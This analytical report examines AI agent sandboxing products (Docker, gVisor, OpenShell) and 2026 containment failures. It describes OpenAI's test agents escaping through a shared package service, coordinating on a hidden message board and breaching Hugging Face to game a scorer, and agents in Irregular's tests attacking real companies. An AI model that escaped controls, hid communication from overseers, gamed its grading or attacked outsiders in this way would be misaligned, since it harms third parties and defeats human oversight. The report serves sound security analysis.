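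Docker's *AI governance* lists users, kit authors and the organisation's administrators as the three sources of policy. A kit is a reusable package of tools, settings and network rules. Each agent needs some rules of its own, if only to reach its maker's servers, so its maker could write part of the policy by publishing a kit. A company can prevent this by putting an administrator's policy in force, after which permissions from users and kits no longer count. Programmers can still add further prohibitions, according to Docker's *Organization policies*. The agent's maker can still update the agent, but that doesn't change the proxy or the microVM.

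Docker warns that its default list of approved addresses includes broad patterns, one of which covers many Google services besides AI models. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends that staff start with a profile that permits common development services, then add what each project needs in a small file kept beside the code. Colleagues can review that file like any other, but the agent can normally write to the project folder, so a person should approve any change to the file before another session uses it.

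Docker's *Why AI Agents Need Isolation* (2026) says Docker wrote its own program for running microVMs, instead of using Firecracker, because it wanted one that also worked on Windows and Mac. That makes sense for a product aimed at laptops, but attackers have had years to test Firecracker, and Anthropic's lesson that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself applies to Docker too.

### gVisor and three agents

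gVisor supplies a strong boundary and almost no policy. Perot and Chen gave each of their three agents different abilities. OpenClaw had a web browser, PicoClaw could work with GitHub, and Hermes Agent had separate sandboxes for running code, browsing and collecting web pages. The models ran on the same machine, also inside gVisor. An agent could be administrator in its own sandbox without having any such power over the host.

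This boundary did not stop OpenClaw from publishing data during the demonstration. The agent took a screenshot of a web page but could not display it in its chat window, so it uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting site, without being told to, and replied with the link. The demonstration had no list of approved destinations. The upload was harmless because the picture showed gVisor's public website, but if it had shown a customer's invoice, the agent would have published that too, even with gVisor working as designed.

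PicoClaw's GitHub token was also loosely protected. It was stored in a settings file inside the agent's own sandbox, where the agent could read it. For real use, Perot and Chen suggest keeping credentials and the software that decides policy outside the sandbox, so that the agent can't alter either. They still want the agent's core program inside, because an agent that repairs itself needs full control of its own code. If it breaks something, the user can restore an earlier state.

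The agents' makers had no influence over gVisor, but they did affect how finely the demonstration could apply it. Perot and Chen did not put each of Hermes Agent's tool calls in a separate gVisor sandbox, partly because gVisor is hard to build into existing applications. They call gVisor "necessary, but not sufficient" for containing an agent. They are convincing that it isn't sufficient, but less convincing that it is necessary, since Docker's product doesn't need it.

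### NVIDIA's OpenShell

OpenShell, the sandbox that Red Hat connected to Anthropic's hosted agents, supplies much more of the software that stores and enforces policies. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a gateway, which stores policies and credentials for many sandboxes, and a supervisor in each sandbox. The supervisor applies the file and process limits, then launches the agent as a restricted process. It also runs the proxy that checks outgoing connections.

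The deployer chooses whether to run NVIDIA's sandbox in a container or a microVM. NVIDIA says that its policies are out of the agent's reach, but the supervisor that enforces them runs in the same sandbox as the agent. In a container, a flaw in the shared kernel could expose the agent, the supervisor and the host. Docker's proxy is further from the agent because it runs outside the microVM.

OpenShell's network rules are unusually precise. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell blocks every connection unless a rule names both the destination and the program that may connect to it. The shop could let its package installer reach a registry without giving the agent's other programs that access. If the agent tries an unlisted address, OpenShell blocks the attempt and asks a human operator whether to allow it. An approval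 lasts until somebody deletes the sandbox.

For some kinds of traffic, the rules can also distinguish between requests to the same service. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read data through an interface but not write it. It also keeps real credentials away from the agent and adds them to a request only after its checks succeed. Requests to the AI model take a separate route, and the agent never receives the model's key either.

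Two defaults are looser than this description suggests. Rules about individual requests start in "audit" mode, where OpenShell records a violation but lets the request through. And if the host's kernel doesn't support the Linux feature that restricts files, the sandbox runs without those restrictions and reports a serious warning. The deployer can set OpenShell to block the requests and to refuse to start without file restrictions. NVIDIA also worries about friction, and recommends beginning in audit mode because untested rules may break the agent's work.

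An agent's maker can't edit an OpenShell policy, but it can make the policy outdated by changing which servers and programs the agent uses. The policy has to name these, and they differ between agents. When NVIDIA's *Supported Agents* appeared in April 2026, the default policy fully covered Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot, partly covered OpenCode, and didn't cover Codex. OpenShell also blocks a program's connections if the program's file changes during a session, so an agent that updated itself mid-session would probably lose its network access.

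| | Docker Sandboxes | gVisor demonstration | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the boundary? | MicroVM around the whole agent | gVisor's kernel around each agent and its services | Restricted process inside a container or microVM |
| Who writes the policy? | User, kit authors or administrator | Whoever builds the system | Deployer, starting from NVIDIA's default |
| What can the agent connect to at first? | Sites on a default list | Any site | Only what the policy lists |
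| Where are the keys? | On the host | Partly in the agent's own settings | Outside the agent's process |
| What can the agent's maker change? | The agent, and any kit it publishes | The agent | The agent, which may then need a new policy |

### A harness from one company and a sandbox from another

OpenAI's agent-building kit makes it routine to combine OpenAI's harness with another company's sandbox. If the shop used the kit for bug fixes and chose Modal as the sandbox provider, OpenAI's harness would send Modal's sandbox the model's request to run the tests, and the sandbox would run them. The shop would decide which sites the sandbox could reach.

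The shop can also adjust those limits during the job. In an example from Modal's *Networking and security*, the customer's program starts with open network access while it installs packages, then narrows access to a couple of services. The cloud version of Codex also normally goes offline after installation, but Modal's customer decides when to narrow access and by how much. The same command can widen access again, so the program that issues it must run where the agent can't reach it.

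Under this split, the deployer controls the sandbox where commands run, but the developer still decides which actions become commands. If the harness fetches a web page or calls a connector itself, that action happens outside the sandbox. The deployer therefore has to ask the developer which tools run where, and ask again after updates.

Some independent agents offer the same choice. Hermes Agent, for example, lets users choose where to run its commands. Perot and Chen chose Docker and ran that copy of Docker inside gVisor. The agent's developers did not have to design anything for gVisor, because the agent already supported Docker.

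If a developer leaves no such opening, customers depend on a sandbox supplier to support each agent separately. In *Support Cursor CLI as a Docker AI Sandbox agent*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user reported that they couldn't get Cursor's agent to log in through Docker's general-purpose set-up. Docker has since added Cursor to its list of supported agents.

Security layers can also interfere with one another. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a security restriction on some Ubuntu computers stops Codex's built-in sandbox from starting. It recommends making an exception for OpenClaw alone rather than relaxing the restriction for the whole computer. A user who just wants the agent to work may well relax it for the whole computer anyway, and end up with weaker protection as a result of trying to use two layers.

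### Reasons to buy the sandbox separately

The shop's programmers probably won't all use the same agent. With built-in sandboxes, an administrator has to write the rule "no access to the customer list" separately for each product, and the products define a limited network differently. With an independent layer, one policy can cover all the agents. Docker's organisation rules, for example, apply to every agent that a licensed programmer runs in a local sandbox, and produce one set of logs, though Docker's cloud sandboxes need a separate network policy.

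A separate layer also protects against mistakes in the agent maker's own software. Inside Docker's microVM, for example, the Claude Code flaws that let code run before the user agreed would have exposed the project folder but not the programmer's other files. The shop would also have depended less on how quickly Anthropic released a fix.

These products make it easier to switch agents because the policy and logs stay in place. If a rival developer releases a better model, a company has to change the agent and a few network rules, but its security staff don't have to assess a new sandbox. This also gives the company some bargaining power with the agent's developer.

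But the shop may then find it harder to leave the sandbox supplier. To switch from Docker to OpenShell, it would have to rewrite its kits and organisation rules, because OpenShell has its own policy format. Sakkinen's Landstrip shows that two sandboxes can read the same policy file, but the larger suppliers have not agreed on a shared format. Without one, the shop depends somewhat less on the agent's maker but more on Docker.

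Supporters of independent layers also argue that a product with many customers gets more scrutiny. This is plausible for gVisor, because customers running very different agents all have reason to test it by attacking it. It is less certain for newer products, since a product can have many users without many people having examined its code.

### What an outside layer misses

Docker and OpenShell can detect that an agent has changed a file or contacted a server, but not why it did so. OpenShell can distinguish reading from writing, which is an improvement on filtering by site alone, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular change. Anthropic knows more about its own sessions and can use that in its rules.

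Filtering also works poorly for sites with many uses. Docker warns that once a deployer approves GitHub's address, an agent could send data out through it, but blocking GitHub would stop the programmer from pushing the bug fix. OpenShell's finer rules help, but somebody has to write and maintain them, and the outside supplier may be tempted to make them too strict because it bears less of the inconvenience.

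Customers must also trust the supplier of the isolation layer. Docker's proxy decrypts the agent's web traffic to add keys and apply its rules, then encrypts it again. Docker describes this as a man in the middle by design. The proxy runs on the customer's computer, which limits the risk, but a flaw in it could expose more than a flaw in the agent would. NVIDIA supplies OpenShell "AS IS", without a warranty.

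Independent layers also fail. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter, the same part that failed in Cowork, that could let an agent send data outside its approved network. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately comment. The flaw had apparently existed for a long time before it was found, even though Vercel Sandbox has many customers. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

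### When everyone uses the same layer

Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared machinery seems to favour using different sandboxes, but that depends on who would be harmed. Suppose the shop uses three agents, any sandbox has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year (an invented figure), and separate sandboxes fail independently.

| | Three different sandboxes | One shared sandbox |
|---|---|---|
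| Chance that at least one agent gets out | 5.9% | 2% |
| Chance that all three get out | 0.0008% | 2% |
| Average number that get out | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The average number of failures is the same, but with a shared sandbox they happen together. If all three agents can reach the same customer list, the first leak does nearly all the damage, so the shop is better off with one sandbox. The shop also has only one product to update when somebody finds a flaw.

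The balance is different for society because when thousands of companies rely on one product, they may all need help in the same week, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. A popular sandbox is also a more valuable target for attackers, which could raise the 2%, although more testing could lower it. Each company has a reason to choose the popular product but little reason to consider how many others use it.

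Putting one sandbox inside another reduces the risk if the two have different weaknesses. If two independent layers each fail 2% of the time, both fail 0.04% of the time. The real figure will be higher if the layers share code or have the same address on their approved lists. Kingscote prefers nested layers, with gVisor inside a larger system that monitors programs and network traffic throughout. This setup is probably right for a laboratory that tests dangerous abilities, but a business with two programmers would struggle to run it.

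### Nadella's argument about insiders

Microsoft's chief executive makes a broader case for controls outside the model in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that engineers could trace what traditional software did to particular code, but can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He says a model provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility for the result.

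Nadella therefore wants companies to treat models like insiders, such as employees with access to important systems. An honest employee can still make a mistake or have a password stolen, so companies establish each person's identity, limit what that person can do, and keep records. Nadella would do the same for models. He would also assume from the start that a model is compromised, and make sure that an authorised person can stop it in the middle of a task.

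The comparison is useful, though employees also behave well because they fear dismissal or prosecution. A company can't count on that with a model, so it has to rely more on technical limits. Nadella made the same argument at a bank's event in Sydney in November. Commenting on that event, Neely (2026) points out in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that a brilliant analyst doesn't automatically get signing rights over the company's money. Judging how capable someone is and deciding how much authority to give them are separate tasks, and different people should do them.

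Nadella also warns against relying on one model to monitor another, because the company may end up with "nested black boxes" that nobody understands. He thinks models should test each other, but fixed controls outside a model must determine what it can reach. This is a fair criticism of a product that depends on a classifier and leaves its sandbox off.

Much of this argument is compatible with developer-built containment. Nadella wants controls outside the *model*, and Anthropic's virtual machine meets that condition even though Anthropic also made the model. He more clearly asks that the deployer be able to set the policy independently. A developer could satisfy that by building the mechanism and giving customers full control of the rules.

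Nadella also doesn't apply his advice on variety to containment. He says no important outcome should depend solely on one model, and the same rule would discourage everyone from relying on one sandbox product. Yet he wants the industry to standardise on more advanced containment technology. These aims are compatible if the standard covers interfaces and policy formats, so that several products can meet it.

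Microsoft would profit if companies followed this advice. Kingscote's market survey includes Microsoft Execution Containers and a sandbox service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A customer who decides to trust the model least will spend more on the layers around it, and Microsoft can sell those layers whichever company made the model.

The other suppliers have interests too. Docker sells its organisation-wide controls and has its own agent. NVIDIA gives OpenShell away, but it sells more chips when companies feel safe running more agents. gVisor comes from Google, which also makes Gemini. AIR gets publicity for its security business when it finds a flaw in somebody else's sandbox.

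Their arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to prefer claims that a customer can test. Docker's *Comparing Different Approaches to Sandboxing* (2026) rates the attack surface of Docker's microVMs as "Minimal" and that of traditional virtual machines as "Large", without measuring either. A customer can't easily test those ratings, but it can put a dummy key in Docker's proxy and check whether the agent manages to read it.

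## OpenAI's research sandbox and the Hugging Face breach

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training models it had not released, so nobody outside the company could test or replace the containment around them. OpenAI designed, ran and monitored the environment that was supposed to hold them. In July, agents running mostly on one of these models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

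### The environment and its one exception

According to OpenAI's technical report, each training or test run had its own container in the cloud, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Some runs could open web pages through a filtered service. Others, including the tests that led to the breach, had no direct internet access.

These agents still had to install software packages. OpenAI didn't want them to contact public package registries, so it connected them to a copy of Artifactory, the software company JFrog's package service, that it hosted itself. Many runs shared this copy, which had internet access so that it could fetch the packages. Anthropic made a similar compromise with Claude Code's "Trusted" list.

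When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach, it called the sandbox "a highly isolated environment". The individual containers were highly isolated, but every one that could install packages was connected to a service that could reach the internet.

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, to prove that the attack worked. OpenAI uses it to measure how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block hacking in its products, and without the products' usual instructions or automatic review of actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A laboratory measuring a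 model's full abilities must remove much of that protection, so it depends far more on containment than an ordinary deployer does.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent could not download. The agent tried to get them through Artifactory, a package service, and failed. Four days later another agent with a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not have to break anything, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that let them write to Artifactory.

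By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in Artifactory that gave them internet access. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who handled the emergency in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

OpenAI had a clearer chance to stop on 27 June, the day after agents took administrator control of Artifactory. A security monitor flagged suspicious activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

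OpenAI responded more fully only after the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory on 4 July and caused an outage. It opened a security incident the next day, and responders found signs of the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt Artifactory, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

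By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes this as a second undetected breakout, two days after the clean-up. Between 10 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

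On 19 July an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which by then had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The next day OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

It apparently had no legal duty to do so, because the relevant laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

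### The agents' motive

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the second message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

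Many of these agents had tasks that may be impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents had soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

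These agents went on for days. This matters for containment because a designer might reasonably have assumed that an agent would stop once it had the answer, or once the effort was out of proportion to the reward.

### Who was responsible for what

OpenAI did nearly all of the five jobs itself.

| Job | Who did it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building the mechanism | OpenAI, using JFrog's Artifactory | Artifactory had unknown flaws, and OpenAI's design relied on it |
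| Setting the policy | OpenAI | Supposedly separate runs shared a service and a login |
| Running it | OpenAI | Staff let a run continue on 27 June, and tests resumed on 7 July before anyone in charge understood the message board |
| Checking it | OpenAI | Its monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests |
| Paying when it failed | OpenAI and Hugging Face, at least for their own clean-up | Hugging Face had no say in the tests |

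JFrog bears only part of the blame. Its product, Artifactory, had serious flaws, which JFrog fixed after OpenAI reported them. But METR understands that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and the first message board did not depend on any flaw. OpenAI blocked the agents from connecting to the internet directly but let Artifactory connect to it. By Anderson's reasoning, that made Artifactory, a large commercial package service, part of the containment.

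JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) points out that OpenAI hosted the product itself, and says JFrog can patch its own cloud service at once for every customer. JFrog sells that service, and faster patching would not have helped much here. By JFrog's account, OpenAI had fully patched its system within two days of the first security event. The agents got out again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

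OpenAI had the most room to improve in checking. It already used models to read its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

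OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. More alerts alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's staff had already seen the message board in late May and again on 27 June, and the tests continued both times.

### An ordinary failure or a new kind of attacker

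Several security specialists think OpenAI made basic mistakes. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident "a major security operational failure". He argues that designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume an attacker will eventually get out, so they limit what the attacker can reach next. OpenAI instead gave all its agents a shared component with internet access.

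Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a live package proxy, because people or other agents could have fetched the packages and put them in a read-only location. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now at the AI Now Institute, says "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident. The security company Bitdefender blames OpenAI for failing to isolate its test system.

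OpenAI acknowledges that it missed early signals, but it puts more weight on what was new about the breach. It had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. It calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents divided up the work and shared discoveries, so each could build on what the others had learned. OpenAI says its controls reflected the threat as it understood it at the time.

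The attack was new in that hundreds of agents found and combined unknown flaws in two companies' systems within days, which few human attackers could match. But the critics have the better argument about the sandbox's design. A read-only package store with no internet connection would have closed both the message board and this escape route, without anyone having to predict a particular flaw in Artifactory. It would have been less convenient, because researchers would have had to choose the packages in advance.

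OpenAI also had reason to expect trouble. According to The Stack, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. On 1 July, a week before the second breakout, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk about agents that might try to take over the computers they run on. He recommended microVMs over containers and gVisor, but a microVM around each agent would still have left the agents connected to Artifactory.

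### Would an outside operator have done better?

If OpenAI had rented its sandboxes from a specialist company but had written the network rules itself and connected the same package service, the agents would probably have got out in much the same way. In a small part of this incident, a sound mechanism from an independent supplier could not make up for a customer's policy. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a sandbox provider. Modal's technology chief, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own isolation had held.

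An outside company that ran the whole environment might have done better, especially on 27 June. Its business would have been selling isolation, so agents using one customer's system to get into others would have been a sign that its product was failing. It would have had no stake in the test results and less reason to let the run continue. With a contract that let it stop any run without asking, it could have ended this one.

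An outside supplier would also have had disadvantages. When a model's job is to hack, suspicious network activity may look like a normal part of the test, and an outsider would know less about what the test was supposed to involve. The supplier would also need to read the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI found so useful in hindsight, and laboratories guard that reasoning closely. OpenAI let METR read over a thousand full transcripts but, to protect OpenAI's intellectual property, let it publish only 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Outside evaluators, including the security company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have had containment failures too.

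The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, advises organisations to add security products from other suppliers to the AI provider's own controls. That is sensible for customers, but a second product helps a laboratory only if it also covers the exceptions the laboratory makes to its own controls. OpenAI most lacked someone who had the authority to reject the design or stop the tests and had no reason to want the results. An outside operator or a sufficiently independent internal team could have filled that role.

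### Controls that are independent of one another

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required every workload in that research environment to use a microVM. At first it also cut off all outgoing network access. It blocked Artifactory and later removed it from the environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack.

Under the longer-term plan, OpenAI should protect each security objective with "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". Risky workloads now have two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services they can still reach, so that none of these services is an easier way out. It bars risky workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly.

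OpenAI intends its two layers to be independent of each other, like the paired filters in NIST's catalogue, but both depend on OpenAI. If the same company designs and runs the two layers, a mistaken assumption or an executive's rushed decision could weaken them at the same time.

OpenAI has also tried to rely less on the judgement of on-call staff. It now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the run on 27 June should have stopped. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

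OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to make these changes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The changes have not closed every gap. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted a chatbot outside its environment. The network controls had failed again, though this time OpenAI caught the agent before another company reported a break-in.

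### Anthropic's disclosure in October

Anthropic had a milder problem with its own tests. In October 2026 it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

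Fortune reported that a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, but the police said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary, whereas Anthropic's problem seems to have been mostly one of policy, since the company had let some tests use the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent tests of unreleased models. The company found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside systems in the tests that ran inside its sandbox tooling, but it did find that models had made use of errors in how staff had configured the sandbox. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

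Both developers set the rules, ran the tests and were slow to notice that their agents were affecting outsiders. Neither the owners of the websites nor Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

### Who examined the breach

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to help confirm what the agents had done in OpenAI's network, at Hugging Face and elsewhere. CrowdStrike also helped identify improvements. OpenAI says it retained such experts to assist its lawyers. That is common after a breach, but it makes CrowdStrike an adviser to OpenAI rather than an independent reviewer.

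METR and Redwood Research were more independent. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The investigators' remit left out much of what matters for containment. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the late-May sighting and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators' questions were about how the agents behaved, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were out of scope, so the investigators did not judge the design of the sandbox or the remedies.

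There was also too much material for three people to read. The agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The three therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no access to the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

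Jackson and Ford's main objection is that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". In Gujarat, plants had both chosen and paid their auditors. METR's refusal of payment dealt with the money but not with who chose the investigators. METR acknowledges that its researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

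OpenAI's own report also has gaps. It omits the instructions that OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. To explain a containment failure, they would also need the network design and a record of who decided to keep the tests running.

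## Test environments run by outside evaluators

Developers also have outside evaluators test their unreleased models, often in sandboxes that the evaluators build and run. The developers then depend on the evaluators' containment. In the summer of 2026, two such evaluators, Irregular and AISI, found that agents in their environments had acted against real companies or people on the internet.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. According to ComplexDiscovery, it raised $80 million in September 2025 and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic uses such partners because they offer an independent view of its models and more varied tests than it could build alone. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a model typically goes through at least thousands of simulations before release, and that results are usually due in two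 or three days.

### An open connection in a sealed test

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had got into a real organisation's systems from Irregular's environment.

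As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a hidden flag, here by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real company, which Claude attacked, reaching a database of live records. In another, Claude published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the sixth, a research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

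Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

The July count was also too low. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It occurred in a single run in January 2026, so an agent had reached the internet from one of these supposedly sealed tests about six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It says the model in the January run broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, which suggests the test also needed a reliable way for an agent to stop.

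### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding

In its July account, Anthropic blames both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding", which are different faults. A misconfiguration would mean that Irregular intended to close the connection but set up the machines wrongly, while a misunderstanding would mean that the two companies had different ideas about whether the connection should be closed.

Some evidence supports each explanation. Irregular told the Wall Street Journal that the models weren't supposed to be able to get online, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). But a source told Sabin that the laboratories and Irregular weren't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, for a kind of test that typically has internet access. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. An engineer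 at Irregular might therefore have seen an open connection and thought it normal, while whoever wrote Anthropic's prompt assumed it was closed. The companies' public accounts don't settle which explanation is correct.

Either way, both companies controlled something that could have exposed the fault.

| Part of the test | Who controlled it | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and network | Irregular | Try to open a public website from inside the sandbox |
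| Name of the fictional company | Irregular | Look for real companies with that name before every run |
| Statement that there was no internet access | Anthropic | Compare the statement with the actual set-up |
| The model's usual safeguards, which were off | Anthropic | Ask whether the sandbox was strong enough without them |
| Transcripts and network logs | Each had at least some | Look for connections to public addresses |

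Irregular checked the company name when it designed the test, but missed the matching real site because it was obscure. It also says monitoring is hard, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in.

That is a fair point about monitoring an agent's behaviour, but a weaker excuse for missing the network traffic. In a sandbox that should have no internet access, any connection to a public address is wrong, so an alarm for such connections doesn't need to distinguish a legitimate attack from a harmful one. The alarm works only if both companies agree that the sandbox should be sealed, and here they may not have agreed.

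Anthropic's false statement about the network probably made things worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In July Anthropic put much of the blame on that statement, but by September it thought it had been too generous to the models. When it replayed parts of the Python registry run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Mythos 5, mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task, and their behaviour as reckless. It still believes none of this would have happened if the sandbox had been sealed as intended.

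The same bias can cause a check that relies on a model to fail. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors, which read an agent's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the agent's argument that everything was simulated. A network log records a connection regardless of what the agent argues.

### One supplier and four laboratories

Anthropic's rivals had used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had understood that the test was offline, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real domain.

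Meta's disclosure followed a day later. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed another company's internal systems. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Meta's contractor. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity, and how it decides to reduce safeguards for a test.

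Google came last, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test Irregular was running. Google had known since the end of July but thought it didn't have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

These cases have less in common with the summer's other incidents than the headlines suggested.

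| Case | How the agents reached the internet | Did a matching company name play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular, four runs | Connection open by mistake | Yes |
| Anthropic at Irregular, the other two runs reported in July | Connection open by mistake | No |
| OpenAI at Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Yes |
| Meta at Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Probably |
| Google at Irregular | Connection open by mistake | Yes |
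| Anthropic and OpenAI at AISI | AISI allowed it | No |
| OpenAI's own sandbox (the Hugging Face breach) | Flaws in a package service | No |

Irregular says that all the disclosures about its tests concern the same issue, which it traces to "a single evaluation scenario". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents occurred in a different scenario. A connection left open across several tests would suggest a fault in how Irregular set up or checked its sandboxes, rather than just a badly chosen name in one test.

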